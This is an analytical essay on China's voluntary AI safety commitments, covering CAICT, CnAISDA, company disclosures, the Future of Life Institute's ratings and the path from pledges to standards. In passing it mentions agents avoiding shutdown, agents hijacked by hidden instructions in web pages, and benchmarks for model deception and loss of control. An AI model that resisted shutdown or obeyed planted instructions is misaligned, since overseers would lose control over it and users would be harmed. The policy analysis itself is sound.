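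Other evidence fits Singer's explanation less well. After the signing, CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data. According to Concordia AI, it also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, much as the Seoul Commitments do. CAICT evidently did not object to companies studying thresholds. Perhaps it objected to making them promise thresholds in public, in which case Singer's explanation would still be partly right.

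The range of signatories may also have mattered. Data protection and penetration tests apply to all 17 companies, but a threshold for catastrophic misuse would have little relevance to Megvii's face-recognition business or to a mobile operator. This is a guess too, but it requires no assumption about what the government wanted.

Singer's explanation of why China needed its own version is better supported. The organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer doubts that the companies' absence showed a lack of interest. China often launches a domestic project before joining a similar international one, because policy ideas last longer there if they originate in China. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first international AI safety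 summit, in November 2023.

### The research promise of 2024

In the sixth promise, companies commit to "vigorously advance" frontier safety and security research. This includes assessing risks in new applications such as agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The risks named are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Companies also promise to share their findings with the public and develop AI that does good.

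"Frontier" here refers to new uses of AI, while in the Seoul Commitments it refers to how capable a model is. A model with modest abilities that steers a new kind of delivery robot would therefore fall under the Chinese research promise but not the Seoul Commitments. A chatbot of unprecedented ability clearly falls under the Seoul Commitments but fits the Chinese wording less well, because a chatbot is hardly a new application.

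Companies could study two of the named risks with familiar methods. To study bias in a hiring agent, a company could give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare its decisions. The company would use much the same fairness methods that CAICT recommended in 2021, though bias could also enter when the agent searches for candidates and writes to them.

Companies could keep the promise about "uncontrollable elements" with very different projects. One might investigate why a warehouse robot fails to stop when its camera is dirty, which is a problem of sensors and emergency brakes. Another might study whether an agent with a task to finish tries to avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers care most about the second question.

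The Seoul signatories promise to keep investing in ways to assess risks, define thresholds and check that safeguards work. For biological weapons, they would have to work out how to measure how much a model helps an amateur. The Chinese promise contains no equivalent task. It also sets no budget, staffing level or deadline, so a company with thousands of engineers could keep it by publishing one paper on biased agents.

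Some signatories were already doing more ambitious work. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method for supervising models more capable than their supervisor. Concordia AI explains that two strong models debate a question, and the debate helps a weaker model learn to judge well and give the strong model better feedback in training. The paper falls under the promise's heading but matches none of its examples. It appeared within weeks of the signing, too soon for the promise to have prompted it.

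### CnAISDA and the 2025 framework

In July 2025 CAICT led the release of a revised text, the 2025 Commitments Framework, under the name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in AI safety talks. CnAISDA had launched that February at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under MIIT, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). None of these is a commercial AI developer.

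CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, found few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing models. Some of its members do test models, but CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff or budget in June 2025. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

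The association's ties to the government are close but not fully clear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who promoted CnAISDA in Paris, said it had government support. AI Frontiers later reported that an official from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had confirmed this. The head of an NDRC centre for innovation also spoke at the Shanghai meeting where CnAISDA released the framework.

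At its launch, CnAISDA called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines. The English version of its proposal also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks only for early warnings about such systems. Members of the same association launched the 2025 framework five months later, but neither its English nor its Chinese version contains red lines or thresholds.

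The first five promises are almost unchanged from 2024. The changes to the sixth are easy to miss, because CnAISDA's announcement, which CAICT wrote, describes only additions. Companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". But the promise no longer mentions bias, discrimination, uncontrollable elements, agents or embodied AI.

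The new wording gives companies more reason to study what criminals or terrorists could do with a model. A company might remove a model's refusals and test whether it can plan a cyberattack or help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen. If the model gave real help with a biological weapon, the company would have promised to "prevent" that misuse, a promise missing from the 2024 text, but it would still have no explicit duty to withhold the model.

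The 2025 wording gives companies less reason to study agents that escape control, because its details cover only misuse and an agent can escape control without being misused. The promise's heading does mention safety risks in frontier fields, which could include loss of control. AI Frontiers says the revision puts slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, which is fair for misuse but overlooks the missing words about control.

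The framework does not define "high-risk scenarios", so a company might look to CAICT's other work for guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT report from November 2025 that did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia found the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these dangers. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, reasoning that it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

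CAICT had much more to offer on cyberattacks. In its tests of 15 coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes only 53.7 per cent of the time. A company that relied on CAICT to interpret the promise would therefore probably study cyber misuse first, although CAICT's January 2026 report did mention biological and chemical weapons.

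The new seventh promise is about international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in discussions abroad and share their experience of finding, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise to teach the public about AI and help narrow the gap between countries that benefit from it and those that do not. The promise does not include a specific research topic, but it could still influence research methods, since companies can only compare their results with those of foreign laboratories if both sides accept the tests.

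The framework's main audience seems to be abroad. At a meeting attended by four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, CAICT presented it as proof that Chinese industry wanted to work with other countries. The English translation also suggests a foreign audience. The Chinese preamble says that self-discipline is key to winning society's trust, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community".

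### Whether DeepSeek stayed out

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments, meaning the July framework. If DeepSeek had refused to sign, it might show China's best-known AI start-up was losing interest in safety promises.

A reader commented below the article that it was highly misleading. The reader said that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises.

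CAICT's announcement of the framework does not fully support either side. It lists no companies, so DeepSeek is absent, but so are Alibaba, Tencent and every other developer. Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have seen a separate list, but their article does not cite one. The announcement also does not indicate that DeepSeek was invited and declined.

The reader's description does not fit the text well either. The framework is written as a set of promises and presented as a code of conduct, with no schedule of tasks. CnAISDA's members launched it, not AIIA. However, those members are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and most of the promises make sense only for organisations that build and sell AI. So it is plausible that companies were meant to sign later, as the reader assumed, but nothing in the announcement confirms this.

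CAICT says it will work with "signing companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosures and tests. The phrase could refer to companies that signed the new framework, which would mean there was a second round of signatures, or to the signatories of the 2024 commitments, which the announcement describes as the basis for the new text. In the second case, CAICT expected DeepSeek to help carry out the framework whether or not it signed again.

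## What companies disclosed about keeping the promises

The companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments promised, among other things, to red-team their models before release. A company discloses this practice when it tells the public about it, and complies when its engineers actually red-team before every release. Verification means someone outside the company finds out whether the company's statement is true. A company can comply without telling anyone, or describe a procedure that its engineers skip when a launch is late. One of the six promises is to disclose safety measures, so a published statement helps keep that promise, but it is only weak evidence that the company keeps the other five.

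### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT began collecting accounts of companies' practices in March 2025, and by late July CAICT and AIIA had published them on a new website. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies took part, and the site has 43 entries on typical practices under the six promises. The entries cover safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response, among other subjects. These examples all concern organisation, testing or infrastructure. CAICT mentions no entry on frontier safety research, although it says the disclosures cover that promise too.

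Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that summer's World AI Conference, describes the entries as brief, relatively generic summaries of common practices, with little detail about what any one company does. The small number of entries also suggests limited detail. The site has 43, but it would have 108 if each of the 18 companies had written one for each of the six promises. Either most companies reported on only some of the promises, or a single entry can cover several companies.

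A company might write a generic entry such as "A professional team red-teams our models before release", which would be true of almost any company that employs testers. In a specific entry, it might report that 12 testers attacked a model for three weeks with 5,000 prompts, that 2 per cent of the attacks worked, and that the company postponed the launch until the figure was below 0.5 per cent. (Both examples are invented.) Another laboratory could copy or criticise the method in the second entry.

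The same website listed five new signatories, which brought the total from 17 to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE. None of them is known mainly for large language models, and Moonshot was still not listed. CAICT gave the same total of 22 in January 2026. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still mentions 17 companies.

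If all 18 companies that reported were signatories, they included at least 13 of the original 17, and at least four of the 22 signatories reported nothing. That is a respectable response rate, given that companies faced no penalty for not reporting.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and Zhipu

DeepSeek apparently took part, according to the reader who disputed AI Frontiers' account of the 2025 framework. The reader's comment linked to CAICT's site but did not describe DeepSeek's entry, so it is evidence that DeepSeek reported something but does not show what.

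DeepSeek received an F in the 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. DeepSeek had not answered the institute's questionnaire, and the institute urged it to publish a safety framework and a governance structure. DeepSeek may have told CAICT about its safety team in 2025, but whatever it disclosed did not satisfy this panel a year later.

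CAICT's report briefly describes Alibaba's practices but does not present the description as an entry from the disclosure site. According to the description, Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has set out compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. An outsider could ask to see these points but could not judge from the description whether they are strict. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. It also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour. The institute still gave Alibaba a D-, partly because the company had not published a safety framework.

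CAICT's description of iFlytek is more specific. The company audits the code of its training platform, the interface through which its models answer requests, and its web administration pages, and runs penetration tests on all three. It checks for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field, and for flaws that let users exceed their permissions or let unauthorised programs send requests to the model. An independent tester could try the same attacks if iFlytek allowed it. CAICT does not say how many flaws the company found or how quickly it fixed them.

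The clearest example comes from ordinary computer security, probably because engineers have had decades to agree on what SQL injection is and how to test for it. They have no equally settled way to describe a test of whether an agent would resist being switched off, so a company would have to explain much more to disclose one.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. The institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparations for responding to incidents. Of the questionnaire's 34 questions, 16 are about protecting whistleblowers and six are about testing by outsiders before release. Every company receives the same questions, so readers can see which ones each company left unanswered. Such gaps are much harder to see in short summaries of typical practices.

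### Which practices were new?

A company that described its red team in July 2025 may have set it up in response to the promises or years earlier. A reader would need dates or a description of the company's practices before December 2024 to tell which, and the published accounts of the site include neither.

Some of the signatories' safety work certainly predates their signing. Ant Group, for example, launched its testing platform Yijian 2.0 in July 2023, 17 months before it signed. Other work was compulsory anyway, because a company that had already released a chatbot had needed to test it for CAC's assessment.

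This testing may also differ from what a foreign reader expects. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes asking Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The question is harmless by Western standards, but in the sample red-teaming questions for Chinese models, the subject falls under "undermining national unity". A company that trained its model to avoid such questions could truthfully report that it red-teams before release, and readers couldn't tell from the entry whether anyone had tested the model for help with cyberattacks.

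The Future of Life Institute came to a similar view of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It wrote that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

Companies have since taken further steps. The autumn 2026 issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and curbs on cyber offence for Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot was not among the 22 known signatories, which is a reason not to credit the promises with every improvement that followed them.

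### The plan to test what companies report

When CAICT announced the CnAISDA framework in July 2025, it planned tests as well as disclosures. Its January 2026 report still treats such tests as a future step. CAICT suggests that the industry could use controlled test environments and cooperate with third parties to check that companies' disclosures are true and that the measures work.

CAICT gives the example of a project by the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singaporean government supports. The foundation had companies from several countries test their AI systems within a common framework, then published reports on shared problems and good practice.

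Testing would be a good way to check some disclosures. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot reveals another customer's data in at most 1 per cent of attacks, and a tester succeeds in nine of 300 attacks of the same kind. If the company's figure were right, the tester should expect about three successes, and nine or more would occur in fewer than one such test in 200. The tester would have good reason to doubt the disclosure, or to ask whether the company had used easier attacks.

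Other disclosures can't be checked with a benchmark and require access to the company's internal records. To check whether a company red-teams every update, a verifier could choose five updates at random and ask for test records dated before each release. To check whether a safety leader has real authority, the verifier could ask for a case in which that person delayed a product.

It is unclear whether CAICT had begun to verify companies' disclosures by late 2026. Its ordinary benchmark rounds do not verify them, because the scores are anonymous and outsiders cannot match them to disclosures. CAICT itself could privately compare the two for any company that it has tested and that has sent it a report.

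The benchmark could eventually help check the promise on frontier research. CAICT released version 2.0 in full in February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* explains that the frontier part of this version deals with self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new scheme. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

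In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by AIIA. Soon afterwards OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China and prompted warnings from several government agencies. AIIA responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests. CAICT had planned a similar combination of disclosure and testing for the original promises, but AIIA's response deals with one product and the companies that host it. It is unclear whether signatories also made a second round of disclosures under the original promises in 2026.

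Outsiders could score companies on AIIA's six promises without waiting for CAICT. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues did this for the eight promises of 2023, using a detailed rubric for each promise to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The method is limited because a company that does careful work in private scores no better than one that does nothing, but this also gives companies a reason to publish more.

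### Have companies kept the Seoul Commitments?

In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy, but it did not define fulfilment. It most likely meant publishing a safety framework, which each signatory had promised to do by the Paris summit. This is the easiest part of the commitments for an outsider to check.

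A stricter test would be whether companies follow their frameworks. That is much harder to judge, because the most important promise is to stop if safeguards cannot make a model safe enough, and a company that has never reached its threshold has not yet had to keep it.

The Future of Life Institute tracks both publication and implementation. The table compares its 2026 index with its November 2025 record (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

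| Company | Signed | Framework, November 2025 | Framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | Published, substantially implemented |
| Meta | Yes | Published, implementation unclear | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation unclear | Published, implementation in progress |
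| xAI | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | Published, implementation in progress |
| Zhipu | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | Not published |
| Mistral | Yes | Not listed | Not published |
| Alibaba | No | – | – |
| DeepSeek | No | – | – |

The two records contradict each other on Zhipu. Zhipu could have withdrawn a framework, but the institute does not report that it did. The institute may have decided that an earlier document was too thin to count, or it may have corrected a mistake. The 2026 entry seems more reliable because it is newer, agrees with AI Frontiers, and matches the institute's statement elsewhere in the index that Zhipu has no published framework.

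xAI's record shows how far disclosure can be from verification. In November 2025 the institute listed its framework as substantially implemented, on the strength of the company's own survey answer. By the following summer it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of the company's thresholds to its decisions about release. xAI may have changed in the meantime, but the earlier entry might also have been too generous from the start. Anthropic's entry relies on a survey answer too.

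Companies can weaken their frameworks after publishing them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now say that whether they pause will depend on what competitors do. A company that weakens its framework can still comply with it, even though it has promised less.

Judged only by whether they published, five of the seven signatories in the index had complied by June 2026. Mistral, a French company, was one of the two that had not, so the problem is not limited to China. The index does not cover the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, so it gives no reason to revise the October 2025 judgement on either.

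DeepSeek has since published something close to what the Seoul text asks for. On 3 December 2026 it released a summary of a risk policy that sorts models into three tiers and covers four severe dangers, including loss of control (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek was not a signatory in June, so the summary does not change the record of the Chinese signatories. But it is more of a framework than the institute could find from Zhipu, which signed the Seoul Commitments in 2024. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) calls the full document an internal policy, so outsiders can check DeepSeek's conduct only against the summary. Liu doubts whether companies will enforce such rules strictly when safety conflicts with profit.

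Zhipu, by contrast, took a visible precaution by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, though it had no published framework that June. Readers who judge companies only by their documents would miss this kind of evidence.

### How disclosure could affect research

A request for disclosure can make a company do work it had put off, even without penalties. An engineer who has to describe the company's risk baseline may discover that nobody has chosen one, or that two departments measure the same risk differently. To answer honestly, the company has to decide what counts as a failure and how to measure it, which is already a research problem for a subject like deception in agents.

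Disclosure also lets companies compare methods. If one company reports that it tests agents by hiding instructions in web pages, a competitor can quickly try the same attack. This only works if the disclosures are detailed, and the July 2025 entries seem to have had little detail. Companies have some good reasons to withhold it, since criminals could use a full description of a successful attack and rivals could copy a clever defence. They could still publish the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate without revealing the prompts.

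CAICT may learn more from the exercise than the public does, because it asked signatories for information about their safety teams and test data, while the site has only summaries. If nearly every company could describe its penetration tests but only two had anything to report on loss of control, CAICT would know which risk companies were doing little about. It could then add a benchmark round on that risk or bring the two companies together with the rest. CAICT has not published such an analysis of the 43 entries.

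The same process could also lead companies away from difficult problems. An entry about staff training is easy to write and carries little risk. A company that reported its agent disabling a shutdown command would be disclosing an alarming result that its competitors might never have looked for. As long as CAICT accepts both as equally good evidence of keeping a promise, companies have more reason to report the training.

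## How voluntary pledges and tests become standards and law

A company can break an AIIA pledge without being fined, but it may still take the pledge seriously if it expects the government to make the same commitment compulsory later. It would then have a reason to start any necessary research before the law required it. That expectation is more reasonable if AIIA's pledges and CAICT's tests have led to standards or laws in the past.

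### Four kinds of document

Standards lie between pledges and binding rules, which differ in who issues them and what happens to a company that ignores them. MIIT's AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, coordinates the ministry's industry standards for AI, while TC260 handles national standards for AI security.

| Document | Who issues it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | An industry body such as AIIA | No legal penalty, but perhaps a loss of reputation |
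| **Industry standard** | A ministry such as MIIT | Usually no penalty, but customers may prefer a competitor |
| **National standard** | The national standards authorities | No direct penalty if the standard is only recommended; legal liability if it is mandatory |
| **Binding rule** | CAC, often together with MIIT and other agencies | Warnings, fines or a suspension |

A regulator can give a voluntary standard legal force by using it as the test for official approval. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes draft requirements for generative AI that a standards body published in October 2023. Under the draft, less than 4 per cent of a training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Regulators were already refusing to register models until satisfied that the models were safe,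 so a company that ignored such a standard could have trouble launching its product.

### The pledge on recommendation algorithms

In January 2025, Singer argued that AIIA's involvement had foreshadowed Chinese regulation before. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote a self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, the recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

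AIIA worked on two pledges in that period. On 31 May 2019 it published a draft *Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline*, whose 18 articles cover subjects such as privacy, transparency and human control. DigiChina's translation contains nothing specific about recommendation algorithms or deepfakes.

The other pledge fits Singer's claim better. In early 2019, CAC asked AIIA to form a Cyberspace Technical Committee to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee drafted the pledge for companies that use recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news, videos or products each user sees.

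The table compares the three promises Sheehan reports from this pledge with two sets of CAC rules. The later set took effect in March 2022, and DigiChina has translated it in full. A dash means that Sheehan's account does not cover the subject.

| Subject | Committee's pledge, 2019–2020 | CAC's online content rules, December 2019 | Recommendation rules, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User data** | Protect it | – | Set up systems for data security and personal information |
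| **Choice** | Respect users' right to choose | Respect that right, without details | Let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe them |
| **Content** | Spread a "positive and healthy online culture" | Promote "positive" information and resist "negative" content | Spread "positive energy" and show mainstream values on front pages and in trending lists |
| **Workers** | – | – | Protect the pay and rest of workers whom algorithms assign to jobs |
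| **Competition** | – | – | Do not use algorithms for monopolistic behaviour |
| **Registration** | – | – | File details of influential algorithms within 10 working days |

All three promises recur in the 2022 rules, which make the promise about choice much more specific. Officials can warn a company that breaks that provision and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is trivial for Alibaba or ByteDance, but a suspension could be expensive.

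Other parts of the rules came from elsewhere. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the clause on workers was a response to a 2020 magazine exposé about food delivery drivers, who ran red lights to meet algorithms' deadlines. Sheehan thinks China's market regulator probably asked for the competition clause when it agreed to co-sign the rules. The idea for the registry may have come from a Chinese legal scholar's 2016 proposal or from New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

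CAC also dropped a protection that resembled one in AIIA's general pledge. Companies making that pledge would promise to keep testing their algorithms to prevent discrimination by race, gender, age or religion. CAC's draft rules, which DigiChina published in translation in August 2021, barred companies from using "discriminatory or biased user tags" to make recommendations, but the final version removed those words. It still bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade, but that would not stop an app from showing certain job advertisements only to men.

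### Did the pledge shape the rules?

CAC's interest in recommendation algorithms predates the committee. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company's news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The Communist Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal that month. In September 2017 its website ran three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms. The last article called for corporate self-discipline and better regulation. In April 2018 CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

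The government therefore wanted algorithms to promote approved content well before AIIA wrote a pledge about it. CAC also issued its own rules on the subject in December 2019, within a year of asking for the committee. The simplest explanation for the shared provisions is that the pledge and the rules both reflect what CAC already wanted.

The link is even weaker for deepfakes. A video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet in February 2019, and by April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness. A popular face-swapping app caused another outcry that August. In November CAC banned deepfaked news and required labels on false audio and video. The AIIA committee began collecting examples of deepfake software only in January 2020. It also worked on ways to evaluate detection tools, but Sheehan does not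 mention a pledge on deepfakes.

One company, Tencent, had a more visible effect on the deepfake rules. In May 2020 its research institute proposed replacing "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", a more neutral term that also covered harmless uses of AI-generated media. CAC adopted the term in its 2022 regulation and defined it broadly enough to include AI-generated text. Tencent may therefore have helped bring more of its own products under the rules.

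CAICT could still have influenced the details. CAC knew a great deal about controlling online content but less about the technology. ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors to explain algorithms to CAC officials at one meeting, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites. The committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible requirements with engineers. By 2020, the committee's technical requirements for recommendation systems in news had become an official AIIA evaluation and certificate. No published drafting record shows which clauses, if any, CAC took from this work. The committee's work did give companies early notice of what CAC was considering, though "foundation" is too strong a word for its role.

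AIIA's general pledge also closely resembled a government text. On 17 June 2019, less than three weeks after AIIA released its draft, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) published eight principles for AI. Both documents call for privacy, safety, human control and clear responsibility. The close timing suggests that the two groups drew on the same official and international discussions.

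### Promises without rules, and a rule without a promise

It is unclear whether anyone ever signed the general pledge. When AIIA released the draft, DigiChina wrote that it was uncertain whether all members would join. A later review by the British innovation foundation Nesta still discussed what would happen if the pledge materialised.

Its fourteenth article is the most relevant to safety research, since companies would have promised to "continually strengthen research on the potential risks" of AI. The expert committee's text, as translated by DigiChina (2019), has a similar line about studying the future risks of more advanced AI. Neither the recommendation rules nor the deepfake rules made this research a duty. The 2022 recommendation rules require companies to check their algorithms regularly, but companies can do that with existing methods. CAC also did not adopt AIIA's proposal for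 new kinds of insurance against harm from AI.

CAICT's certificates are also inconsistent predictors of regulation. Sheehan mentions AIIA evaluations of software ranging from face-recognition turnstiles to the frameworks developers use to build neural networks. Face recognition was later regulated, but Sheehan lists no comparable rule for the frameworks.

Regulators can also introduce important rules with almost no warning. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as China's three most concrete AI regulations. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after CAC signed the deep synthesis rules. Over the next eight months, Chinese regulators published a draft and then an interim regulation for generative AI, which left little time to test the ideas in an industry pledge first. A company that watched only AIIA's pledges would have prepared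 for some of the recommendation rules but missed the generative AI regulation, which mattered most to developers of large language models.

### From a CAICT report to a standard

Standards give CAICT a more direct route because its staff often write them. The main example is a draft industry standard on how well a company manages the risks of its AI systems. CAICT led the application to start work on it and says it covers organisation, procedures and risk control.

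CAICT's December 2024 risk report already covered all three areas, as did the AI Safety Commitments, more briefly. The draft standard would turn that advice into requirements an assessor could check. For example, it could specify how often a risk team must meet, or which records the team must keep when approving a model.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT described the standard only as a project it had led through the application stage. It is unclear whether MIIT has since issued the standard. If MIIT does issue it, it will probably remain voluntary, but a state-owned bank could require its AI suppliers to meet it, which would make it compulsory for any company that wanted the bank's business.

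The project is part of a wider plan. In July 2025, MIIT/TC1 published a guide to the safety governance standards the industry needs. The guide adds detail to the safety section of the 2024 national plan, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards worldwide. The national plan called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. MIIT/TC1 has more than 500 member organisations and eight working groups, and safety governance is one of its five main subjects.

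In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of MIIT, announced that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). We can learn little about safety from this total without a breakdown, because it would count a standard for connecting computer chips the same as one for testing whether an agent obeys a stop command, and a voluntary standard the same as a mandatory one.

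Companies help write these documents. Wei Kai of CAICT co-led the World Internet Conference report, and its contributors came from companies including at least 11 of the 22 signatories of the AI Safety Commitments, such as Alibaba, Huawei and SenseTime. Engineers who help draft a standard know what it will require long before competitors outside the committee do. Their companies can also argue for tests that their products already pass, and a standard that used those tests would change their research very little.

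Sometimes the standard comes after the law. The Internet Society of China (2025) issued an association standard on managing algorithm safety, which covers accident prevention, emergency response and staff training. CAICT proposed the standard and drafted it with companies including Alibaba, the video platform Kuaishou and the operator of the delivery service Meituan. The binding rules on recommendation algorithms had applied to companies for about three years by then, so CAICT was helping them carry out an existing duty.

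The order was similar for labels on AI-generated content. CAC had required some labels since 2019. In March 2025, CAC and three other agencies issued detailed measures, and a mandatory national standard specified how to apply the labels. The law came before the techniques it needed, and ten months later CAICT was still calling for better watermarks. CAICT also reported that information about a picture's origin often disappears when someone compresses or edits the file, and that one platform may be unable to read another's labels.

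### The November 2026 convention on AI agents

On 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations launched a self-discipline convention on AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The founders include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), they promised to take the lead in carrying out eight measures and to accept oversight from industry associations and the public:

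1. Build systems for verifying and trusting agents.
2. Build shared infrastructure to connect them.
3. Make different companies' agents work together.
4. Strengthen defences against flaws and attacks.
5. Improve internal oversight and management.
6. Protect users' data and consumer rights.
7. Bring agents into more industries.
8. Widen access to basic agent technology.

The measure on trust calls for the most new research. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a hotel room for at most 600 yuan a night, and the agent contacts the hotel's agent. A digital signature can prove that the request came unaltered from the customer's agent, but not that the agent is still doing what the customer wanted, because a web page it read may have contained hidden instructions to book somewhere else. A signed spending limit would block a room at 900 yuan, but not a room for 500 yuan in the wrong city. Researchers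 would need a way to express the customer's wishes precisely enough for the hotel's agent to check the request against them, or a reliable way to detect that someone had hijacked the customer's agent.

Better defences would require research for the same reason. Protecting users raises a different problem, since an agent has to share some information to be useful. A hotel, for example, needs to know the dates of a stay but not that the customer is visiting a hospital. Encryption does not help, because the hotel's agent is meant to receive the message. The customer's agent has to judge which facts are relevant, and developers have to test whether it still does so when the other agent keeps asking questions.

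Connecting agents mostly requires engineering and agreement. Companies can already build on common formats such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models with outside tools. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent support it. The last two measures aim to spread the technology, and better internal oversight mainly requires management.

In ChinaTechNews's summary, none of the eight measures mentions keeping the ability to stop an agent. AIIA's general pledge of 2019 was clearer, calling for systems that people could supervise and promptly take over to avoid the effects of losing control.

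A future regulation on agents would not by itself show that CAICT's convention had influenced the law, because officials would probably regulate agents anyway. By November 2025, one of China's national AI standards committees had already made agents a priority, and CAC's organisations were studying their risks.

A binding rule would be stronger evidence that the pledges lead to law if it required companies to verify agents across platforms and used a definition or test from work under the convention. The evidence would be stronger still if earlier government drafts had lacked that requirement. CAC published its draft recommendation rules about two and a half years after it asked AIIA to form the technical committee, and a similar interval would put a draft on agents in the spring of 2029. MIIT/TC1 could issue an industry standard sooner, but that would confirm only that CAICT can turn its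 pledges into standards.

### Why a company might start early

Research can take longer than the time between a draft rule and the date it takes effect. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect about six months after CAC published the draft, and the deep synthesis rules took effect in less than a year. If a company needed 18 months to develop a reliable way of verifying agents but started only when the draft was published, and the rule took effect six months later, the company would be a year late.

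The possible losses can make an early start worthwhile even when the rule is far from certain. Suppose the research costs 10 million yuan, and a company without a compliant product loses 2 million yuan a month once the rule arrives. If the company waits and the rule arrives, it pays for the research and loses 24 million yuan during a year without a compliant product, a total of 34 million. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 34p million yuan, where p is the probability of the rule, while starting now costs 10 million. Starting now is cheaper if p is above 10/34, or about 29 per cent.

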